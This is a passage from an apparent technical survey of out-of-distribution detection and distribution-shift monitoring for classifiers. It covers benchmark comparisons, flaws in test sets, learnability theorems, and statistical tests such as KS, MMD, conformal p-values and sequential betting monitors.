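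They also tried to predict, without any OOD data, which detectors would suit a new network. Their predictor measures how tightly the training features cluster around their class averages and how well those averages line up with the classifier's weights, then typically shortlists about 8 of the 22 scores. When they fitted it on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another, the best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best of all 22. But a random shortlist of the same size achieved more than half of that gain, and a developer without OOD data can't tell which score on a shortlist is best. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist.

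### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on three kinds of medical image. One classifier recognised dividing cells in tumour tissue, another instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third distinguished brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The near-OOD images included other cancers, other instruments, and brains damaged by strokes. The table compares the near-OOD results with OpenOOD's for ImageNet.

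| Method | ImageNet | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.497 | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.554 | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.560 | 0.402 | 0.765 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.760 | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 |
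| Energy | 0.759 | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 |

ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far the features deviate from the directions in which ID features usually vary. The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on ImageNet. On surgery, ASH and energy did worse than guessing, which means they tended to rate OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. The classifier gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on ID images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. It had apparently learned to use "grasper" for any instrument that didn't clearly belong to another class.

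Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that scores based on features do better here because medical images vary less than ordinary photographs and the classifiers have only a few classes, but they haven't tested this explanation. They also warn that the top result may be misleading. The many-layer Mahalanobis distance uses early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it easily detects a different scanner or stain. It separated one set of tissue images from the ID data almost perfectly when the type of cancer, species, scanner and institution all differed, but did much worse when only the type of cancer differed.

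### How a test can mislead

Some OOD test sets contain many ID objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD test sets commonly used with ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet's classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% of SSB-hard and 25.6% of the textures, but only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. Sometimes the labels overlapped, as with Places' "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". In other cases the ImageNet object was incidental, as in a photograph of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, that also showed oranges, which are.

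This contamination penalises better classifiers. A strong network recognised the oranges and gave the photograph high confidence, which counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four popular collections, the FPR@95 of both softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance improved on all four, and the Mahalanobis distance improved more each time.

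The effect on OpenOOD's near group could be large, because SSB-hard is half of it. Suppose OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the sample, so that 41.6% of its images contain ID objects. A detector that recognises every ID object would score those images like any other ID images, so each would have an even chance of outscoring a random ID image. If the detector separated the remaining images perfectly, its AUROC on SSB-hard would be 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79. With a perfect 1 on NINCO, its average for the near group would be 0.90. The leading result of 0.822 would then be much closer to the practical maximum than it appears, and a detector could pass 0.90 only by flagging images that contain ID objects.

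Bitterwolf and colleagues built their own replacement, NINCO, and checked each image by hand. Many detectors tested on it did not consistently improve on softmax confidence. The researchers also made simple artificial images, of the kind a broken camera might produce, and several methods that did well on photographs missed them. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a more recent collection, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, also selected by hand.

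Results also look too good when researchers tune a method's settings on the same OOD data they test it on. Zhang and colleagues list Lee and colleagues' 2018 paper on the Mahalanobis distance among those that did this. In that paper, a refined version that combines many layers did far better than the plain distance. OpenOOD tuned the settings on separate OOD classes, and on CIFAR-10's far group the many-layer version had an AUROC of 0.739, against 0.897 for the plain distance. The two studies also used different networks, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

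The medical benchmark used different images for choosing settings and for testing, but took both from the same near OOD collections. The many-layer method fits its weights to examples of OOD data, so it was fitted to examples of each shift in the test, which is a second reason to doubt its average of 0.961. OpenOOD has a milder form of the problem, since its OOD validation images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test sets.

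An average over several datasets can hide a failure on one of them. ViM averaged 0.807 over the three medical near groups but scored 0.984 on brain scans and 0.627 on tissue, so the average is of little use to a laboratory that examines tissue. A small number of ID images can also be a problem. The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* lists only 181 ID test scans for the brain benchmark, so a threshold that flags 5% of them depends on about nine scans.

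The experimenter also chooses which shifts to test, and no benchmark can sample them at random, as Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge about NINCO. Some choices favour particular methods. ImageNet-O, another common test set, consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 gave them high confidence, which puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage. OpenOOD's test on CIFAR-100 favoured outlier exposure, whose training outliers resembled one of the near test sets. It had the highest score on near OOD images, 0.883, but scored 0.814 on far ones, where a method that uses no outliers scored 0.884.

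### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Guérin and colleagues object to the whole design of these tests. They prefer out-of-model-scope detection, where the goal is to stop as many wrong predictions as possible, whether or not the inputs are novel. Their CIFAR-10 network shows how far this goal can differ from detecting novel inputs. It classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and 80.4% of slightly brightened ones. Suppose it receives 900 ordinary photographs and 100 brightened ones, and that the brightened ones count as OOD.

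| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | 843 photographs: both monitors should accept | 57 photographs: only an error monitor should flag |
| OOD | 80 photographs: only an OOD detector should flag | 20 photographs: both monitors should flag |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 100 brightened photographs. It stops 20 of the 77 errors and withholds 80 correct answers.

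If the OOD images belong to new classes, the bottom-left cell is empty because none of the classifier's answers can be right, but the errors on ID images remain. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD datasets and two networks. Even for new classes, it missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, and it missed more when the shift was a change in appearance or an adversarial attack.

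The 7% depends on how many OOD images the test contains. If the test has equal numbers of ID images and images of new classes, and the model misclassifies 6.3% of the ID images, a perfect OOD detector stops 94% of all errors. If only one image in a hundred belongs to a new class, the detector stops 14%. Most models in use receive far more familiar inputs than novel ones, so the objection is stronger in practice than Guérin and colleagues' figures suggest.

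The choice of aim also changes which detector looks best. Krumpl and colleagues measured three AUROCs for each method, averaged over their 56 networks.

| Method | OOD against correctly classified ID | OOD against misclassified ID | Misclassified against correctly classified ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
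| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Softmax confidence is good at detecting misclassified ID images, while GRAM is no better than guessing. When a monitor flags a misclassified ID image, an ordinary OOD benchmark counts it as a false alarm, which lowers softmax confidence's score even though catching these errors is useful. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that simple probability-based scores were the best at detecting misclassified ID images on both of their main architectures.

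Detecting novelty can still be useful when the prediction is right. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag changes in appearance that they should accept in the full-spectrum setting. In medicine, they argue, training data is often too scarce to make a model reliable on every scanner, so it may be more useful to detect that the scanner has changed. The many-layer Mahalanobis distance separated the unfamiliar kinds of brain scan from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 1.000, which would count as a complete failure under the full-spectrum rules.

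A classifier can also be right by luck. The brain-scan classifier has two classes, so if it guessed at random on scans from a new machine, it would be right about half the time. A perfect error monitor would not flag those correct guesses. A doctor would rather know that the classifier had never been tested on that machine, and an OOD detector could flag the problem on the first scan, before anyone had the diagnoses needed to measure the error rate.

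## Can a detector work without examples of what it must catch?

Developers build most of these detectors from in-distribution data alone and rely on unfamiliar inputs to score differently. Li and colleagues argue that this is misguided for detectors based on ordinary classifiers, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. On their account, feature distances show whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based scores show whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign, but neither establishes whether the input came from a different distribution.

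### Features the classifier had no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it photographs of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

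To estimate how well a network's features could separate ID from OOD inputs at best, researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both. A real detector has no such OOD examples. With networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a hand-selected collection of other classes. They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because although the error is a good estimate of the limit, a linear oracle only limits linear scores, and some detectors use nonlinear ones such as the Mahalanobis distance.

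Actual detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they have no way to identify which features matter. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the only difference between OOD and ID inputs is that one feature averages 4 higher on OOD inputs. The squared deviation of that feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.995. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 512, so ordinary variation in the other 511 obscures the difference and the AUROC drops to about 0.64.

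When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist photographs. A developer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will be can't make this choice.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings that included scanned documents and newsgroup posts. A linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it. The gap varied a lot. For office memos that the network had never seen, the best detector scored 0.937 and the classifier 0.985. For posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier 0.88.

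An earlier test on the memos had given one detector an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. Balachandran traced this to a mistake in the test. Memos were among the classes used to train the network and fit the detector, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. After retraining without memos, its AUROC was 0.911.

### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on logits can also fail when an ID input is ambiguous or an OOD input looks clear-cut. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier should have low confidence on them. Li and colleagues found that such scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also found that classifiers were as confident on close-ups of striped textures as on ImageNet photographs, and that every score tested performed near chance on the textures.

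They also measured FPR@95 for 14 networks on three OOD collections. Softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average, and the highest logit, the energy and the entropy of the probabilities each accepted over 60%. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. This last result is weaker evidence against the scores, because those pairs have the same three labels as the training data and a developer might want the model to accept them.

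### Remedies that bring in other data

Larger models with broader training do better. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 83% with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on a large collection of internet images. Even with that model's features, the oracle's error was over 5%, and all six ordinary detectors did worse.

Some of the benefit of scale comes from training on the same things the detector is later supposed to flag. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, though hardly more accurate on ImageNet. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned features for the supposedly unknown classes.

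More ID data doesn't necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues fitted a three-class final layer on top of a trained network and estimated how uncertain its weights were. With more training data, this uncertainty shrank and detection got worse. They conclude that ensembles, which measure a similar uncertainty, also measure the wrong thing. The argument is weaker for ensembles of whole networks, because enough data determines the weights of a single linear layer, but flexible networks can make the same predictions on every ID input and still make different ones elsewhere.

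Outlier exposure supplies examples directly, but it can make the classifier less accurate. A network trained on CIFAR-10 in this way became better at detecting most new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Its accuracy under covariate shift fell by over 10%, plausibly because it had been trained to be unsure about a wide range of images, some of which resemble unusual pictures of its own classes. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported almost no drop in accuracy with the same weight on the outlier term, so the effect seems to depend on the details of training.

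The most direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The extra class can only work if its examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet, and in a task such as driving, those inputs keep changing.

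### What it means for OOD detection to be learnable

These experiments leave open whether a cleverer method could succeed with ID data alone. Learning theory addresses this with a precise definition. Suppose a detector h accepts or flags each input. Let R_in(h) be the share of ID inputs that it flags, R_out(h) the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, and π the share of deployment inputs that are OOD. The detector's risk is its overall error rate:

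R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h)

If 10% of inputs are OOD and the detector flags 5% of ID inputs and misses 40% of OOD ones, its risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085.

An algorithm A receives a sample S of n ID inputs and returns a detector A(S). The developer also has a set of possible situations, each a pair of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution, and doesn't know which one is real. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call OOD detection learnable over this set if some algorithm satisfies

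E[R(A(S))] − inf_h R(h) ≤ ε(n) for every pair in the set

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and inf_h R(h) is the lowest risk that any permitted detector could achieve. In words, one algorithm has to come close to the best possible detector in every situation on the list, given enough ID data. (The full definition also counts ID inputs that receive the wrong class.)

In ordinary supervised learning, the list can include every distribution, provided the classifiers aren't too flexible. Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible for OOD detection. One reason is that ID and OOD inputs may overlap. Suppose ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The best detector flags every input above the threshold

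1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

which is 1 if half of all inputs are OOD, 2.10 if a tenth are, and 3.30 if a hundredth are. A sample of ID inputs contains no information about π, so no algorithm can choose the right threshold in all three cases.

AUROC doesn't depend on π, but a similar theorem holds for it because the best ranking depends on whether the OOD inputs follow N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1).

Two distributions have disjoint supports if, roughly, no input can come from both. Fang and colleagues prove that even when the ID and OOD distributions have disjoint supports, detection is not learnable with a finite VC dimension, the usual limit on flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. For fully connected neural networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs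 is finite.

Digital images meet that condition, but this is of little use. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. A detector that accepts only images identical to its training examples would satisfy the definition, because with enough training data it would see every image of appreciable probability. But at any realistic sample size, it would flag almost every new photograph.

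### Two worlds with the same training data

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger result for disjoint supports. It holds for detectors of any complexity, even if the algorithm can set how many examples it collects. The main part of the proof compares two cases in which each input is a single number.

In world A, ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every OOD input is 2. World B has the same ID distribution, except that the small probability in a tiny gap around some point y is moved to 3. Every OOD input in world B is exactly y. In both worlds, the ID and OOD supports are disjoint.

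If the gap is one millionth wide and the developer collects 1,000 examples, there is at least a 99.9% chance that world A's sample contains nothing from the gap. The same sample could then have come from world B, so the algorithm has to return the same detector for both. If that detector accepts y, it misses every OOD input in world B. Flagging y alone would not raise the error rate in world A, but y could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is a different world B for each position. To catch the OOD inputs in all of them, the detector would have to flag nearly everything between 0 and 1, which is where all of world A's ID inputs lie.

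Suppose the algorithm accepts any given point between 0 and 1 with probability p. Its risk is about πp in world B and at least (1 − π)(1 − p) in world A. Raising p increases the first and lowers the second. They are equal at p = 1 − π, where both are π(1 − π), so no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk. With 10% OOD inputs, this limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a system with no detector. More examples don't help, because the gap can always be narrower.

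The set of situations in this proof can be very simple. Garov and Chaudhuri use the class of detectors that flag a single point between 0 and 1, which has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a perfect detector for every situation in the set. Their result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that these conditions are enough for learning.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their thresholds using unlabelled deployment inputs. It applies a technique from statistics, which it traces to work by Huber in 1965, of comparing two worlds that the available data cannot distinguish. A detector could observe exactly the same inputs in both worlds even though different ones are OOD in each, so these detectors also need an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

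### Assumptions that make detection possible

The simplest helpful assumption is that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every input in the ID support. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it flags fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill the ID region. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Fang and colleagues also find that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues works in this case if the input space is bounded.

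The number of examples that this guarantee requires grows very quickly with the number of features d. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the ID region into cubes small enough that one example covers a whole cube. If the region is at most R wide, there are at most M = (2√d R/τ)^d cubes, and

n = (M/ε) ln(M/δ)

examples are enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. For a region ten times as wide as the gap, an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, two features require about 155,000 examples and ten features about 9 × 10²⁰. Real features often vary in far fewer directions than their number suggests, so a detector may need much less data than this. But the theorem itself promises nothing useful for a network with 512 features.

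Smooth densities can replace the gap. A density f is Hölder continuous if, for some constants C and γ,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ

so it can't jump suddenly. If the OOD density is smooth and the supports are disjoint, the density must be zero at every ID input and can rise only gradually around it. With C = 10 and γ = 1 in one dimension, at most 0.1% of OOD inputs can lie within 0.01 of a given ID example. A detector that accepts small neighbourhoods around its examples therefore lets few OOD inputs through. This rules out world B, where all the OOD probability sits on one point. If the ID density is smooth instead, the detector can accept only regions where examples are plentiful.

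Fang and colleagues give another condition, that ID and OOD inputs together cover the input space fairly evenly. Suppose an equal mixture of the two has a density between 1/b and b everywhere, relative to a measure of volume that the developer knows. Suppose also that the developer is choosing from a limited class of detectors that contains a perfect one. The developer can then pick the detector that accepts the smallest volume while still accepting every training example. If that detector flags a share ε of ID inputs, it accepts at most a share b²ε of OOD inputs. With b = 2, wrongly flagging 1% of ID inputs means missing at most 4% of OOD inputs. With b = 10, the limit is 100%, so the bound is useful only when ε is much smaller.

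A developer can also assume something about the shape of the ID region. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from examples of one category only, which is the same problem as OOD detection with a single ID class. It restates a classical result that such learning is possible exactly when the intersections of finitely many allowed regions have a finite VC dimension. The algorithm accepts only points that lie in every allowed region containing all the examples.

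If the allowed regions are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, this means accepting the smallest rectangle around the examples. For an error of 5% with 95% confidence, about 350 examples are enough with two features, and about 200,000 with 512 features. The developer needs far fewer examples than under the gap assumption because this assumption is much stronger. If the ID region isn't a rectangle, the detector may accept OOD inputs in the rectangle's corners.

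Learning fails for half-planes, even though they seem as simple as rectangles. A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line, and the VC dimension of half-planes is only 3. But their intersections include polygons with any number of corners, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite. Suppose nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on a circle. The detector accepts the polygon whose corners are the outermost examples, which touches the circle only at those corners. It therefore flags nearly every new ID input, however many examples there are.

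Ben-David and colleagues add a further condition for learning when the detector's accepted region must be one of the allowed regions. The algorithm must be able to choose among regions that fit the examples in a way that means it rarely accepts any particular point it isn't forced to accept.

Garov and Chaudhuri use the same circle to show that a convex ID region, one without dents or holes, is not enough in two or more dimensions. Their results all assume disjoint supports, and they depend on whether the required number of examples can vary with the unknown distributions or must be fixed in advance.

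| Further assumption | Number of examples may vary | Number of examples fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Gap of known width | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| Smooth ID or OOD density, with known constants | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| Convex ID region, two or more dimensions | Not learnable | Not learnable |
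| Convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Learnable | Not learnable, even with a known maximum width |

When the number may vary, the algorithm eventually stops by itself, but nobody can predict how much data it will need, which is awkward for a developer with a fixed dataset.

### Do real data meet these conditions?

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have such helpful properties. The impossibility proofs also require an algorithm to succeed in the worst situation on the list, and it is far-fetched that every OOD input would sit in an invisible gap. Both points are reasonable, at least when nobody is choosing inputs to defeat the detector. They fit the fairly good results on far OOD images, where a wide gap is plausible. Fang and colleagues think that near OOD inputs may overlap with ID ones, and they do not settle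 when near OOD inputs can be detected. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

A developer can't check the most important conditions, the width of the gap and the smoothness of the OOD density, because both depend on inputs the developer doesn't have. A developer who sets τ too low needs more examples and will see the false alarms on held-out ID data, but setting it too high makes the detector accept OOD inputs, which no test on ID data can reveal. Developers usually choose a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because it fixes the false alarm rate without any information about where OOD inputs begin.

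A gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Garov and Chaudhuri say that the features of a suitably trained network often have such a gap. There was none in the experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and no assumption about smoothness or distance can make up for its absence.

So even a detector that needs no OOD examples depends on an assumption about what OOD inputs will be like. Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the system should flag a change or cope with it, and they consider pretraining on many classes useful, though not a full solution. If the developers of a cat-and-dog classifier expect foxes, they can start from a network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of animal, and test the detector on a few hundred photographs of foxes. This tests their assumption for foxes, but for an animal they didn't think of, they still have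 to assume that the network's features separate it from cats and dogs by enough to exceed the detector's threshold.

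## How can an operator tell that the whole stream of inputs has shifted?

A shift too small to detect in any single input can be obvious in a few hundred of them. Suppose a detector's scores follow N(0, 1) on normal inputs and N(0.2, 1) after a shift. The AUROC on single inputs is only 0.56, and a threshold with a 5% false positive rate flags 7.4% of the shifted inputs.

The mean of n scores varies much less than one score does. Its standard deviation is 1/√n, or 0.071 for 196 inputs. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the mean lies more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero, which is 0.14, then 5% of normal batches cause a false alarm. After the shift, the mean lands above 0.14 with a probability of 80%. For a shift of d standard deviations, the same error rates require

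n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/d)²

inputs, so a shift half as large takes four times as many. The calculation assumes that the operator knows the normal mean. An operator who estimates it from an equally large sample of old inputs needs about 392 inputs in each.

Even very weak detectors become useful in a batch test. In the last section, the Mahalanobis distance barely separated dogs from a network's known classes, with an AUROC of 0.537. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread for dogs and known classes, about 450 photographs of dogs would be enough for a batch test to detect the shift.

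A batch test doesn't identify which inputs have changed, and it is poor at detecting a change that affects only a few of them. If one input in a thousand scores three standard deviations higher than before, the mean score rises by 0.003 standard deviations, and the operator needs about 870,000 inputs to detect it. An operator can therefore use these tests to notice that ordinary traffic has changed, but not to catch an occasional attack.

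### Two-sample tests

Comparing means doesn't detect a shift that changes only the spread or shape of the scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares whole distributions. For every value z, it computes the shares of old and new scores below z, and its statistic is the largest gap between those shares. For the shift of 0.2 standard deviations, that gap is about 8 percentage points. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution.

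A KS test handles one number per input. For inputs described by K numbers, an operator can run one test on each and raise an alarm if any p-value is below 0.05/K. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and near 0 for distant ones. With old inputs x and new inputs y,

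MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are different old inputs, and y and y′ different new ones. The result is high when inputs resemble others from their own sample more than those from the other sample. Take old inputs at 0 and 1, new inputs at 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The average similarity is 0.37 within each sample and 0.10 between them, so MMD² is 0.53. To find the p-value, the operator shuffles the inputs between the samples and recomputes. The two other ways of splitting these four numbers into pairs give −0.02 and −0.52. The true split has the highest value, but with only three possible splits that would happen a third of the time by chance. With hundreds of inputs, there are enough splits for a convincing result. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists MMD as effective for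 high-dimensional data, provided that the kernel is appropriate.

An operator can also train a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has shifted, the classifier's accuracy should be close to chance. On 1,000 test inputs, half of them old, an accuracy above about 53% is statistically significant at the 5% level.

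### Failing Loudly

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images with noise, with rotations, shifts and zooms, or with small adversarial changes. In other cases they removed images of one class or kept only that class. They gave each test between 10 and 10,000 images and repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

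They also ran the test on different representations of the images, including raw pixels, a few main directions of variation, the compressed output of an autoencoder, and the softmax probabilities of an ordinary classifier. The table gives the share of shifts that each of several combinations detected at the 5% level.

| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
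| KS tests on softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder's output | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall added almost no work for a developer, because the deployed classifier already computes the probabilities it uses. The domain classifier did badly with few images, since it has to use half of them to learn how the new images differ from the old.

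Detection rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the shift. With 100 images, the KS tests on softmax probabilities detected strong noise 63% of the time and weak noise 3% of the time. Even with 10,000 images, they detected weak noise in 10% of cases. With 1,000 images, they missed the removal of images from one class in 60% of cases. With the same number of images, they detected a shift in 54% of cases when a tenth of the images had changed and in 84% when all of them had.

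Compressing images into a few numbers can hide a shift, because different images can produce the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues expect this to happen rarely by accident, but they don't present their method as a defence against someone who hides a shift deliberately.

Later work broadly supports these results. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced the measurements for three of the tests to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average, and reported the two datasets separately. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined change of image and class on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) reran the benchmark with newer tests and found that features from a pretrained network helped with small samples, while raw features were better with large ones. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging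 AI* (2024) reports that an earlier comparison in medical imaging found MMD less accurate than domain classifiers or tests on classifier outputs. The 2024 paper still leaves out domain classifiers, because an operator would have to train a new one for every batch.

### Conformal p-values

A p-value can also describe one input. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains how to compute one from any detector, using n calibration inputs that played no part in training it. If higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

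p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

If nine of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. If none do, it is 0.001, the lowest possible value. A normal new input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so an operator who flags p-values of 0.01 or less will flag 1% of normal inputs on average. This holds for any distribution of scores and any detector, even a useless one that would catch almost no abnormal inputs.

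The guarantee requires calibration inputs and normal deployment inputs to come from the same distribution. If they don't, as in the earlier example of a harmfulness monitor, a cut-off of 0.01 flags too many normal inputs, just as an ordinary threshold would.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an operator has just one. With 999 calibration inputs and a cut-off of 0.01, the actual FPR follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, so it lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues derive larger p-values for which the guarantee holds in a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

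The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the FPR. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. But the procedure needs a large calibration set. With 10,000 inputs, α = 10% and a lowest possible p-value of 0.001, it flags either no inputs or at least 100.

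Combining a batch's p-values into one test for a shift is riskier. Fisher's method sums −2 log p over the batch and compares the total with its expected distribution, assuming that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to have low scores, every new input seems unfamiliar. With 196 inputs in the batch and 999 in the calibration set, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes about 6.6%. The rate rises to 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set. The paper gives a correction that depends only on the ratio of the two sizes.

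### Tests that an operator can check continually

Most of these tests are valid when the operator runs them once, on a sample whose size was chosen in advance. An operator who runs an independent test at the 5% level every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. The operator can divide the 5% among all future tests, but each test's share soon becomes tiny. Under one standard division, the thirtieth test needs a p-value below 0.00004.

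Sequential tests accumulate evidence as inputs arrive and remain valid however often the operator looks. Many of them work like a bet. Suppose 5% of normal inputs exceed a certain score. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which is multiplied by 2.9 whenever an input exceeds that score and by 0.9 otherwise. While inputs are normal, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If a shift raises the share of high scores to 20%, the money typically reaches 20 after about 23 inputs.

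A late shift takes longer to detect. Over 100 normal inputs, the gambler's money typically shrinks to about 0.01, and it then takes about 60 shifted inputs to reach 20. A detector can avoid this delay by starting a new game at every input and adding up the money from all the games. This changes the guarantee on false alarms. One will come eventually, but if the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 inputs.

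*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns what to bet on. At each step, a classifier looks for differences between earlier and later inputs, and the system bets that the next input will show them too. It compares the classifier's score for that input with the average score on a calibration set. Because the system bets before receiving the input, it can't gain by fitting noise. The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, but 30 calibration inputs were enough in the experiments.

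These adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than monitors that track a fixed measure. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions and soon arrived at the question of whether a review mentions the restaurant's ambience or atmosphere. A fixed monitor was slow even though it had a correct text description of the change, because the description translated poorly into a direction in the model's feature space.

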